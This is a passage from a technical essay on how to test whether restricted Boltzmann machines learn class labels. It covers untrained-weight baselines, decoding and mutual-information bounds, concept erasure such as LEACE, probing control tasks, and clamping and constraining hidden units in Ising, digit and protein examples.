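where z varies from unit to unit like a standard normal variable. The variance of the input, wᵀCw, is on average s²V, where V is the total variance of the data, summed over all visible units. Putting both into the formula for ρ gives

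ρ² ≈ z²|q|² / (σ_u²V).

Since q = p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀) and σ_u² = p(1−p), the ratio |q|²/σ_u² equals p(1−p)D², where D is again the distance between the class averages. This is the variance that the data would have if every data point sat exactly at its class average. Dividing it by V gives b, the share of the total variance that lies between the classes, and

ρ² ≈ bz².

The average of z² is 1, so the ρ² of an untrained unit is typically about b. If b is large, one more step is necessary. Units with a large z also have a larger input variance, because the gap between the classes is part of that variance. Allowing for this gives

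ρ² ≈ bz² / (bz² + 1 − b).

The result does not depend on the number of visible units, N. When thousands of pixels enter with random signs, the class differences partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √N. The standard deviation within the classes also grows like √N, so the ratio of the two stays the same.

Calculating b doesn't require a network. It equals the average squared correlation between each visible unit and the label, weighted by the unit's variance. In the four-pixel data, every pixel has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, so b is 0.36. In general, a random mixture of pixels correlates with the label about as strongly as a typical single pixel.

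For Ising grids with a magnetization of ±0.7 per spin, the total variance is 1 per spin, and 0.7² = 0.49 of it lies between the classes. The formula becomes

ρ² ≈ 0.49z² / (0.49z² + 0.51).

Half of all standard normal values are more than 0.67 from zero, so half of all untrained units have |ρ| above about 0.55, and nearly a third have |ρ| above 0.7. The histogram would peak near 0.8 rather than at zero.

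The calculation assumes that |m|, the size of the magnetization per spin, is the same in every grid, and that spins within each class are correlated only over short distances. If both hold, the input variance of a random unit stays close to its average. Neither holds well near the critical value of β, where the magnetization fluctuates and aligned patches of all sizes appear, so the figures for the RBM trained at β = 0.443 are rough.

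This baseline depends strongly on temperature. At an inverse temperature of β = 0.5, the exact solution for an infinite grid gives a magnetization of about 0.91 per spin, and the median |ρ| of untrained units rises to about 0.83. If the 4,096 spins did not interact, the median would be below 0.01. The caption of the Ising histogram does not give β, so it's unclear which of these values to compare the histogram with.

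The next table applies the formula to different values of b.

| Share of variance between the classes, b | Median absolute ρ, untrained | Untrained units above 0.5 | Typical largest of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | practically none | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 8% | 0.72 |
| 0.22 | 0.34 | 28% | 0.86 |
| 0.49 | 0.55 | 56% | 0.95 |

The digits probably belong in the middle of this table. In the experiment with small labelled subsets, the cosine between the estimated and the full class-difference vector never fell below about 0.6. The formula for the cosine then implies b ≈ 0.22 if the smallest subsets had one image of each digit, or 0.12 if they had two. In either case, an untrained RBM would already have a right tail for 0s and 1s.

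For the proteins, b is likely to be much smaller. Suppose that at six of the 62 positions one amino acid has a frequency of 80 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other, that all other positions vary equally in both groups, and that the variance at each position is around 0.8. Then b is about 0.01, and a unit with ρ = 0.4 would stand out clearly from 400 untrained ones. In the Ising model, where b = 0.49, the same value would be below the untrained median. The low correlations for the proteins could therefore include better evidence of learning than the high ones for the Ising model.

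A tail alone does not show that an RBM has learned anything about a label, and the paper reports no baseline from untrained weights. That baseline would have taken little computation, since the initial weights are available before training starts.

Training may also lower correlations. Shuffling the weights of a trained Ising unit over the grid leaves their sum unchanged and, because q is uniform, w·q as well. Only the variance of the input changes. If the unit had positive weights on one compact patch, shuffling scatters them over distant spins, which vary more independently of each other, so the variance falls and |ρ| rises. Learning that neighbouring spins vary together can therefore make a unit less correlated with the label. Units whose weights sum to zero, like the two-patch unit in the theory section, have no correlation with it. If most trained Ising units were near zero and only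 a few were in the tail, their histogram would differ clearly from the untrained one at ±0.7, but in the direction of lower correlations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such comparisons into a formal test. One chooses a number that summarizes the result, computes it for the trained network, and then repeats the entire analysis on B networks with random weights. If k of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if none of 99 untrained RBMs does as well as the trained one, p is 0.01.

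In the Ising example, the largest |ρ| would be a poor statistic for comparing trained machines with untrained ones, because untrained machines already reach 0.95 and |ρ| cannot exceed 1. The median |ρ|, or the share of units above some threshold, leaves more room for a difference in either direction.

*PhysSAE* uses a similar test with a stricter comparison group. For each equation, the group contains five untrained networks as well as networks trained on other equations, and a result counts only if it exceeds the group's 95th percentile. The networks trained on other equations show how strong a result any training on similar material would produce. For the digits, a comparable control would be an RBM trained on 2s to 9s and tested on 0s and 1s.

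### A face detector learned without labels

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) included several such controls with one of the best-known claims that a network learned a class without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input, on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. It had nine layers and a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. They then looked for single units that could distinguish faces from other images.

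Their test set contained 13,026 faces and about 24,000 other pictures. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest output and recorded the best accuracy. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the network before training. They also used 100,000 randomly chosen training images as filters, scoring each test image by its similarity to the filter. The accuracies of the best unit or filter were as follows.

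| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit of the untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best training image used as a filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit of the trained network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The researchers chose the best unit and its threshold on the same images they report accuracies for, which inflates those accuracies. But the untrained network's accuracy is inflated in the same way, and it still barely improves on always answering "no", so training is clearly responsible for most of the difference. Filters are a more demanding comparison, because picking one suitable image out of 100,000, without any learning, achieves more than half of the trained face unit's advantage over guessing.

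Le and colleagues also trained the network again after removing every frame in which an automatic detector found a face. The accuracy of the best unit fell to 72.5 percent. The original face unit beat guessing by 16.9 points, so about 9 of those points depend on having faces in the training data. The remaining 8 may come from features that faces share with other objects, or from faces that the detector missed. This experiment tests the role of the training data more directly than a comparison with random weights, because the two networks differ only in that data.

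### Selective units in untrained networks

Random weights sometimes perform better than they did in that study. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) examined AlexNet, an image-recognition network with five convolutional layers, which apply each small filter across the whole image. They gave all filters random weights and showed the network faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more strongly to faces than to the other images (P < 0.001).

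On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed the test for face selectivity. The researchers didn't correct the threshold for the number of units tested, but chance can't explain the result, since it would produce only around 43 units with P < 0.001, and only half of those would favour faces. The selected units also preferred faces in images that weren't used to select them, and they responded much less to scrambled faces. A classifier trained to detect faces from 465 face-selective units did nearly as well as one that used the entire layer. Of 1,000 other object classes, 39 also had selective units, mostly those whose images clustered tightly in the network's responses.

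The network had learned nothing, yet by the standards of many studies of trained networks, this result would be good evidence that it had learned about faces. Varying the width of the random weight distribution from 5 to 200 percent of the usual value also made little difference.

Baek and colleagues then trained the network to classify objects, using three versions of a large image collection. Selectivity for faces fell below the untrained level when most faces were removed from the images. With face images added, the face-selective units became more selective and detection improved, but fewer units were face-selective than before training. Counting selective units would therefore have given the wrong impression of what training on faces did. Judging by the right tail of a histogram could give the same wrong impression if training strengthens a few units and weakens many others.

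The two face studies differ in how well random weights performed, but they also used different tests and network designs. Le and colleagues measured how accurately one unit separates faces from thousands of varied pictures. Baek and colleagues tested for a statistically reliable preference for faces in a small, carefully matched set of images, and even a modest preference can be reliable. No general figure exists for how well untrained units perform, so each dataset and label needs its own baseline.

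### Random transformers and sparse autoencoders

The problem also affects the methods that researchers now use on language models. One of these is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's internal activity. It represents this activity with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this procedure can distinguish a trained language model from a random one.

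They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each original model and on versions of it with random weights. They then gave another language model passages in which a feature was active and had it write a description of the feature. That model used the description to predict which marked words in new examples had activated the feature. The score is the AUC of these predictions.

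For the largest model, the scores of trained and random versions overlapped. The overlap was not due to the test giving everything a high score, because the score fell to near chance when the researchers replaced the vector representing each word with fresh random numbers at every occurrence. In the smallest models, trained versions scored more clearly above random ones.

A likely explanation, similar to the calculation for RBMs, is that random weights largely preserve sparse structure already present in the text. Any given word is absent from most passages, and the autoencoder is designed to find this kind of structure. Heap and colleagues support this explanation with small artificial examples but leave open whether random networks only preserve the structure or also add to it.

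The trained and random models did differ in the range of words their features responded to. In the trained models, this range widened in later layers, while in the random ones features stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore argue that a high average score is not sufficient evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something learned, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing learned. They recommend using random baselines routinely.

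*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar control to the autoencoder itself by freezing part of it at random values. The partly random versions were only 3 to 8 percent worse than fully trained ones at predicting labels from a handful of features. Here too, a feature can help predict a label even if training didn't shape it for that purpose.

### Local texture in a musical RBM

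A histogram also doesn't show what the weakly correlated units do. An example is the RBM that Kobayashi and Watanabe trained on Bach. Their data were piano rolls, black-and-white images with pitch on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal. They cut 56 keyboard pieces into two-bar sections and shifted each section to 12 different pitches, which gave 21,444 images. The RBM had 13,824 visible and 2,048 hidden units.

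In RBMs trained on digits, some hidden units respond to pieces of pen strokes. The researchers wanted to know whether a musical RBM has units that respond to chords or short phrases. For each hidden unit, they calculated how the probability of every note changes when that unit alone is switched on. If visible unit i has bias bᵢ and a weight wᵢ to the hidden unit, the change is σ(bᵢ + wᵢ) − σ(bᵢ). The local patterns they found lasted about a sixteenth note, and none formed a recognizable chord.

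Yet the music they generated from the machine contained chords, including major and minor triads, so they conclude that several units together may encode chords. However, ordinary Gibbs sampling produced nothing coherent, so they generated this music with a procedure that switches on the most probable notes one after another. They also judged the units' patterns by eye and did not correlate inputs with musical labels. A label such as "contains a C major triad" might still correlate moderately with many of these units, just as the magnetization of an Ising grid correlates with units that cover only a small patch.

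The researchers also took 43 sections from each of two pieces, shifted them up or down in pitch, and compared the hidden states of the original and shifted versions. The hidden states formed groups. As a baseline that uses no network, the researchers compared the piano rolls directly, and the same pairs tended to be similar. After a shift of one semitone, for instance, each piece resembled the shifted version of the other piece more than the shifted version of itself, both in the notes and in the hidden states. The groups therefore don't by themselves show that the RBM recognizes a transposed melody.

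A principal component analysis of the piano rolls, which finds the directions in which they vary most, produced similar groups. The two plotted components cover only 3.5 percent of the variance, so this comparison doesn't rule out that the hidden units also encode relations between pitches. But the groups aren't evidence that they do, since the groups are already present in the notes.

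## Decoding: how much all the units together say about the label

Hidden units can jointly carry information about a label even when each one correlates only weakly with it. In the protein RBM from *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, every unit correlates only weakly with the bacterial or eukaryotic label, but a linear classifier that uses all the hidden-unit inputs separates the two groups with an AUC of about 0.9. The paper reports AUCs above 0.9 for all four datasets, though it plots the underlying curves only for the digits and the proteins.

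### The 36 classifiers

The simplest classifier in the study is linear. It gives each hidden-unit input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and a bias b, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(label = 1) = σ(a·I + b),

where I is now the list of all the inputs and a the list of their weights. The other 35 classifiers are neural networks with one or two hidden layers of their own, so they can also use combinations of inputs that no weighted sum captures.

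| Hidden layers of the classifier | Widths tried | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | none | 1 |
| One | 1, 2, 4, … 1,024 | 11 |
| Two, the first of width 128 | second: 1, 2, … 64 | 7 |
| Two, the first of width 256 | second: 1, 2, … 128 | 8 |
| Two, the first of width 512 | second: 1, 2, … 256 | 9 |

Each classifier was trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 128 labelled examples, while the RBM's weights were held fixed. The largest classifier, with one hidden layer of width 1,024, has about 413,000 parameters if it takes 400 inputs, but there are only about 15,000 images of 0s and 1s.

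The supplement describes the classifiers as trained on the RBM's inputs, but the input sizes it lists are those of the raw data, such as 28² for the digits. The listed sizes are probably a mistake, because the linear classifier fails on RBMs whose training forced every ρ to zero, and it could not fail there if it were trained on the pixels.

### A lower bound on mutual information

AUC measures how well one particular classifier ranks examples. The researchers also wanted to know how much information about the label the inputs contain, whichever classifier reads them. Mutual information is very hard to compute for hundreds of inputs, but any classifier provides a lower bound:

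MI(label, inputs) ≥ S + L.

S is the entropy of the label, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. L is the average base-2 logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label on held-out data. The bound holds because mutual information equals S minus the uncertainty about the label that remains once the inputs are known. On average, −L is at least this remaining uncertainty, and the two are equal only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

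If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time on balanced classes and always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9, L is −0.47 and the bound is 0.53 bits. If it is overconfident and always gives 0.99, the bound drops to 0.32 bits, although the accuracy is the same. A low bound may therefore reflect a poor classifier. Held-out data are essential because a network with 413,000 parameters can memorize its training labels and push L towards zero without finding anything general. The researchers use the highest bound among their classifiers as their estimate. This biases the estimate slightly upwards if they compare the classifiers on the same held-out examples.

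For the 0s and 1s, the linear classifier already predicts the label almost perfectly, and the bound levels off close to the maximum of 1 bit as the classifiers get wider. The paper also notes that the weights of the best linear classifier are spread over all the hidden units.

### How weak correlations add up

Suppose we add up the inputs to many units, all of which tend to be slightly higher for label 1. The gap between the class averages grows in proportion to the number of units. If the units vary independently within each class, their variations partly cancel, so the spread of the sum grows only as the square root of that number. The sum then separates the classes much better than any single unit does.

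The general formula is that of multiple correlation. Let r be the list of the units' correlations with the label, and K the matrix of the correlations between their inputs. The highest correlation R that any weighted sum of the inputs can have with the label is given by

R² = rᵀK⁻¹r.

With balanced classes, the class averages of this weighted sum are D = 2R/√(1 − R²) standard deviations apart. If the sum's values are normally distributed, its AUC is Φ(D/√2), the same formula as for a single unit.

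For example, if 200 units each have a correlation of magnitude 0.1 with the label, each alone has an AUC of 0.56. How well they jointly predict the label depends on their noise, meaning the variation within each class.

| Noise of any two units | Signs of the ρ's | R² | AUC of the best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | all positive | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Correlated at 0.01 | all positive | 0.40 | 0.88 |
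| Correlated at 0.1 | all positive | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Correlated at 0.1 | half positive, half negative | 0.69 | 0.98 |

In the third row, the units share noise that adding them up cannot remove, so even a million such units would not get beyond 0.67. In the last row, the classifier subtracts the units with negative ρ from those with positive ρ, which cancels the shared noise and keeps the label signal. All four rows have the same histogram of absolute correlations, a single spike at 0.1. The histogram omits K, so it cannot show how much information the units together carry about the label.

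This also explains how the protein RBM can reach an AUC of 0.9 even though its individual units correlate weakly with the label. For normally distributed inputs, that AUC requires an R² of 0.45. If the noise were independent across units, 400 units with correlations of 0.045 each would be enough to reach it.

A unit can improve the prediction even when its own correlation with the label is zero. Suppose unit 1 has ρ = 0.6, unit 2 has ρ = 0, and their inputs correlate at 0.8. The formula gives R² = 0.36/(1 − 0.64) = 1, so the two together determine the label exactly. Unit 2 measures the noise in unit 1, and the classifier subtracts it. If both inputs are scaled to the same variance, unit 2's weight is four-fifths as large as unit 1's.

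For this reason, the spread of the classifier's weights is weaker evidence of a spread-out representation than the paper suggests. A unit may get a large weight only because it helps cancel noise. If several units receive nearly the same input, the classifier can divide the weight among them in many ways without changing its predictions. A more informative test would be to remove the most correlated units, retrain the classifier on the rest and measure how far the AUC falls.

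Sampling error also inflates R² when it is computed on the examples used to fit the weights. With M units unrelated to the label and n labelled examples, R² is about M/(n − 1) by chance. For 400 units and 1,000 examples this is 0.40, which would look like a strong result. Computing R² on held-out examples avoids the problem.

### When a linear classifier can only guess

If every ρ is zero, then r is zero, and so is R², whatever K is. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the linear classifier defined above, which can do no better than guessing if and only if every hidden-unit input is uncorrelated with the label.

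Training this classifier means maximizing the average log-probability of the correct labels. The slope of this average with respect to the weights is

⟨(u − σ(a·I + b)) I⟩.

A classifier that ignores the inputs has a = 0, and its best bias makes σ(b) equal to ⟨u⟩, the frequency of label 1. At this point the slope is ⟨uI⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨I⟩, the list of covariances between the label and the inputs. If any covariance is nonzero, a small change of the weights along the slope improves the predictions. If all are zero, the classifier can do no better than ignore the inputs, because the average log-probability is a concave function of the weights and bias, so a point with zero slope is its overall maximum.

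The theorem applies only to classifiers fitted by maximizing the log-probability. When such a classifier can only guess, another threshold on a weighted sum may still do better. Suppose a unit's input is always 0 for label 0, while for label 1 it is 1 in 90 percent of cases and −9 in the other 10 percent. The average input is 0 for both labels, so ρ is 0 and the fitted classifier ignores the unit. But the input correctly ranks 90 percent of pairs made up of one case from each label, and a threshold at 0.5 would classify 95 percent of a balanced dataset correctly.

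The same argument extends to classifiers that use other quantities computed from the inputs. For such a classifier to be reduced to guessing, each of these quantities must have zero covariance with the label. A quadratic classifier uses the inputs and the products of pairs of inputs, including squares, so it is reduced to guessing when the two classes have the same means and the same covariance matrix. In the threshold example, the mean square of the input is 0 for one class and 9 for the other, so a quadratic classifier would detect the difference.

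### The same result in concept erasure

Researchers working on language models also reached this equivalence through concept erasure, which edits a model's internal representation so that classifiers can no longer recover some property from it, such as a person's gender. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean representation, or equivalently if every component of the representation has zero covariance with the label. A convex loss is a penalty that curves upwards as a function of the prediction, such as squared error or the log-probability used above. The number of errors is not a convex loss, so the theorem does not cover the threshold at 0.5.

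*LEACE* uses Jensen's inequality to prove that equal class means suffice. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if every data point were moved to the mean of its class. If the means are equal, all the points move to the same place and get the same prediction, so the predictor can do no better than a constant. The March 2023 version of the RBM paper already contains the equivalence for log-probability, with two or more classes, although *LEACE*, which came three months later, calls it previously unnoticed. *LEACE* adds a more general loss and a formula for the smallest edit that makes the means equal. For two classes, the edit has to remove only one direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) links that direction to the difference between the class means, which is the counterpart of the class-difference vector q.

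*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomials of any degree. A classifier of degree N does no better than guessing when the classes have the same moments up to order N, that is, the same averages of all products of up to N components. The paper's quadratic method for equalizing moments transforms each class of images differently, which can leave traces of the class in higher moments. Some modern image networks learned to use these traces after about 16 passes through the data and ended up with a lower loss than on the unedited images.

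More recent methods go beyond averages. *MANCE* (2026) removes differences in means and the leading differences in covariance as separate steps before its main procedure, while *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to make the classes' whole distributions match. Complete success would mean zero mutual information with the label. As *MUtE* (2026) points out, a function that maps every data point to the same value also achieves this, so the goal makes sense only together with a requirement to preserve other information. The RBM described in the theory section has the same problem, since it can remove all label information only by setting its weights to zero.

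*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two refinements for reading correlations. First, once the means are equal, a linear classifier fitted to the same data has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result is no evidence about new data. Second, a unit's input can be uncorrelated with a label overall but still predict it within subgroups. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are smiling (u = 1), half are women (z = 1), and the two properties correlate at 0.5. A unit with input u − 2z averages −0.5 for both smiling and unsmiling faces, so its ρ with smiling is zero. But among women alone, or among men alone, the input reveals exactly who is smiling.

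He and colleagues found this kind of leftover information in four image networks. They erased attributes from the networks' representations, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. In all four networks, linear classifiers could still recover the erased attribute within subgroups. The gap between the overall test and the subgroup test widened as the two attributes became more strongly associated.

### From decodability to learning

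The classifiers show that the hidden-unit inputs contain the label. They don't show that the RBM learned it, because the label may be just as easy to read from the raw data. Every hidden-unit input is a weighted sum of the visible units, so a weighted sum of the inputs is itself a weighted sum of the visible units:

Σμ aμIμ = (Σμ aμwμ)·v,

where wμ holds the weights of hidden unit μ. Whatever a linear classifier finds in the inputs, a linear classifier on the pixels could find too. Given enough labelled examples, the RBM can at best avoid losing what was already there. In the four-pixel data from the theory section, for instance, no set of units can push R above 0.83, the ceiling that the pixels impose.

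Even units with untrained weights lose surprisingly little information about the label. If the noise in the data is independent and equally strong in every direction, M random units keep about M/N of the squared distance D² between the classes, where N is the number of visible units. In Ising grids with a magnetization of ±0.7 per spin and otherwise independent spins, all 4,096 spins together give a D² of about 15,700. With 400 random units, about a tenth of that remains, which still puts the classes about 39 standard deviations apart. Correlations between neighbouring spins reduce this separation, but it could fall a great deal before the AUC dropped noticeably below 1.

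In the previous section's invented protein example, with six informative positions, the raw sequences have a D² of 13.5. Each position's 21 visible units always sum to 1, so there are 1,240 independent directions. By the same rough estimate, 400 random units keep about a third of D², which is enough for an AUC of 0.93. So an AUC of 0.9 from a trained protein RBM may be no higher than untrained weights would give, even though it looks impressive next to the low correlations.

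Mutual information is even less suitable as a test of learning. By the data-processing inequality, the units' inputs can't contain more information about the label than the raw data do, and the input to a single untrained unit usually contains just as much. In the four-pixel machine, a unit with weights (1, 2, 4, 8) receives a different input, from 0 to 15, for each of the 16 possible pictures. Its input therefore contains all 0.69 bits that a picture carries about the label, although its ρ is only −0.59. Random real-valued weights have the same property for black-and-white images of any size, provided the inputs are exact. A flexible enough classifier could in principle recover the picture from the input and then recognize the class by itself.

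The paper doesn't report classifiers trained on the raw data or on the hidden-unit inputs of untrained RBMs. With those baselines, one could measure whether training makes the label easier to decode, for example by comparing how many labelled examples a linear classifier needs in each case. The RBM's samples are better evidence that it learned the difference between the digits. When started from a 0 or a 1, the trained RBM generates recognizable digits of the same class and very rarely switches to the other. The pixels of the training images can't explain this unless the RBM learned from them.

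### Control tasks

Language researchers, who call such classifiers probes, ran into the same problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the representation it is given. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that represents each word by a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence.

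For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a classifier can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They call this a control task and define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Representation | Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
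|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer, width 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer, width 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On the first layer, replacing the linear classifier with a wide network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorizing. Reducing the network's hidden layer to ten units prevented much of this memorizing with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain these classifiers, did not reliably help.

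The last row comes from a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context. A classifier trained on this network is nearly as accurate on the real task as one trained on ELMo's second layer, but the second-layer classifier does much worse on the control task. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second-layer classifier relies less on word identity and more on properties that emerged in training. Accuracy on the real task alone would suggest that training added almost nothing.

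*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. That may be right, but high selectivity doesn't show that training put the property there, since the untrained network has a selectivity of 20.6. A control task therefore complements the untrained baseline but cannot replace it.

Control tasks have also drawn criticism. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorize each word's tag, which makes it a poor imitation of a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the classifier alone. Its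 own method scored 74.48 percent on them, although another test had indicated that the method itself contributes little to its scores. A representation that makes words easy to identify helps with any task that depends on word identity, including one with random tags.

Many recent studies use a simpler control and shuffle the labels among the examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), classifiers of language models' internal states score between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way task, and about 0.33, which is chance, after shuffling. This check is limited because no classifier, however flexible, can predict the labels of new examples if every example gets its own random label. The drop to chance shows that the high scores depend on the real labels, but not whether they are due to the representation or the classifier.

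A useful control must preserve any structure the classifier could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for classifiers trained on internal states from successive positions in a model's written reasoning. The classifiers predict whether copying a state into another run will recover the correct answer, which happens more often for early positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a classifier can succeed by recognizing the position. Another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers examined in the main text beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they must detect more than position.

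Other work adds the equivalent of a raw-pixel baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its classifiers with some that use only the words of the text and others that use the internal states after a random projection to 64 numbers. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the classes.

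For the RBM datasets, a control task would need to preserve which data points are related. Related species have similar protein sequences and usually belong to the same domain of life, so a classifier can do well by recognizing families and memorizing a label for each. A control task would give each family a random label and test the classifier on unseen members of the same families. CelebA contains several photographs of many of its celebrities, so for faces each person could get a random label. For the 0s and 1s, it would be natural to give each writer a random label. With faces, one can also keep all pictures of a person in either the training or the test data, as He and colleagues did, so that the classifier can't do well by memorizing a label for each person.

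## Intervention: clamping units and retraining the machine under constraints

A label can be easy to read from the hidden units even if none of them controls it when the machine generates data. To test for control, one can clamp a hidden unit, holding its state at a chosen value while Gibbs sampling updates everything else. If a unit from the right tail of the histogram controls the label, flipping its state should change the class of the generated data.

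### Clamping the most correlated unit

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues tried this on an ordinary RBM trained on Ising grids of 64 × 64 spins at an inverse temperature of 0.443. During sampling, they manipulated the state of the hidden unit whose input correlated most strongly with the sign of the magnetization, but the magnetization of the generated grids kept its sign.

The likely reason is that the other hidden units outweigh the clamped one. This machine has ±1 units and no biases, so a spin points up with probability σ(2x), where x is the sum of the hidden states, each multiplied by its weight to that spin. Suppose a spin has a weight of 0.15 to each of ten hidden units, all in state +1. Then x is 1.5, and the spin points up with probability 0.95. Clamping one of the ten units at −1 lowers x to 1.2 and the probability only to 0.92. If each of the nine free units has the same weight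 to a hundred such spins, it still receives an input of about 12.5, so it stays at +1 and keeps the spins pointing up. We would have to flip at least six of the ten units at once to make the spins more likely to point down than up.

The clamped unit would have more effect over a very long run, because Gibbs sampling with one unit held fixed eventually converges to the machine's distribution of images given that unit's state. If the unit agrees with the sign of the magnetization in 90 percent of ordinary samples, it will also agree in 90 percent of the samples from a sufficiently long clamped run. Such a run would therefore add nothing to what the correlation between state and label already shows. A shorter run is informative because it tests whether one unit can move the machine out of its current class within a reasonable number of steps.

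Without clamping, an RBM can take an extremely long time to leave a class. In *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Roussel, Cocco and Monasson (2021) calculated how long the magnetization takes to reverse in a simple magnet where every spin interacts with every other. When the interactions are strong enough to magnetize it, this time grows exponentially with the number of spins. Updating a whole layer at a time, as an RBM does, is no faster at reversing the magnetization than flipping single spins.

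The main text of the 2023 paper states that, for both the Ising model and the digits, manipulating the few most correlated units does not determine the label. The clamping test cited for this claim covers only a single unit in the Ising machine, so it does not support the claim in full.

Roussel and colleagues provide indirect support for the digits, though they did not clamp any units. They trained an RBM with ±1 units on 0s and 1s and found that images of the same digit have similar hidden states, while the states for 0s and 1s are far apart. Many units would have to flip together to turn one digit into the other, and their sampling chains stayed with the digit they started from. An RBM trained on all ten digits moves between 0 and 1 by way of other digits, so the difficulty of changing class also depends on what else is in the data.

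### Restricting the label to one unit

Since ordinary training had not produced a unit that controls the label, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues changed the training procedure:

1. Compute the class-difference vector q from labelled examples.
2. After every update, remove from each hidden unit's weights the part that lies along q, by replacing w with w − (w·q / q·q) q.
3. Exempt one hidden unit, the released unit, from step 2.

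Step 2 makes w·q zero, so the constrained units have ρ = 0 on the data used to compute q. In the four-pixel data from the theory section, q is (0.15, 0.15, −0.15, −0.15). The unit (2, 1, −1, −2) has w·q = 0.9, and q·q = 0.09, so step 2 subtracts 10q and leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The new unit compares the two pixels within each side of the picture and no longer compares left with right.

The labels affect training only through q, and the rest of the training uses unlabelled data as before. Each update takes about as much computation as in ordinary training, and there is no adversary to train.

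An RBM uses the same weights in both directions, so the constraint also affects generation. When the machine generates an image, the constrained units together add Σμ wμhμ to the inputs of the visible units. Every term in this sum is perpendicular to q, so only the released unit can push the visible units along the line from one class average to the other. Because the data fall into two classes, the likelihood rises when the released unit's weights line up with q, and training moves them in that direction.

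*LEACE* imposes the same zero-covariance condition on representations after training. If the label of every data point is available, a variant called Oracle LEACE subtracts from each representation the part that a linear regression on the label predicts. With two classes, this moves both class averages to the overall average. The edit does not change the network's weights, whereas the RBM constraint applies from the start of training and leads to different weights.

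### Flipping the released unit

For the Ising model, q is the same at every spin, so the constrained units' weights sum to zero. The released unit learns nearly equal weights on all spins, while the constrained units capture local patterns. Flipping the released unit reverses the magnetization of the generated grids, whereas the test on the ordinary machine failed. The new machine also reproduces the Ising model's magnetization, heat capacity and susceptibility at the temperatures tested.

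A rough argument gives the size of the released weights, w\*. In a magnetized grid, the four neighbours of a spin pull it toward the majority with an average strength of 4β|m|, where m is the magnetization per spin. A machine without the released unit generates grids with no magnetization, so losing a pull of w\* must be enough to cancel the pull of the neighbours. This gives

w\* = 4β|m|,

which agrees well with the trained weights. At β = 0.5, where |m| is about 0.91, w\* is about 1.8. A weight of this size, acting alone, makes each spin point up with probability 0.97 when the released unit is +1 and 0.03 when it is −1. The ten units in the earlier example had a weight of only 0.15 each.

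For the 0s and 1s, the released weights resemble q, the difference between the average images. The researchers started sampling from a real 0, held the released unit fixed for the first half of the run, and then flipped it. Before the flip, the images varied but remained 0s. Afterward, they became 1s following a short transition. The researchers scored the generated images with two other RBMs, one trained only on 0s and the other only on 1s, and the generated digits scored about as well as real ones.

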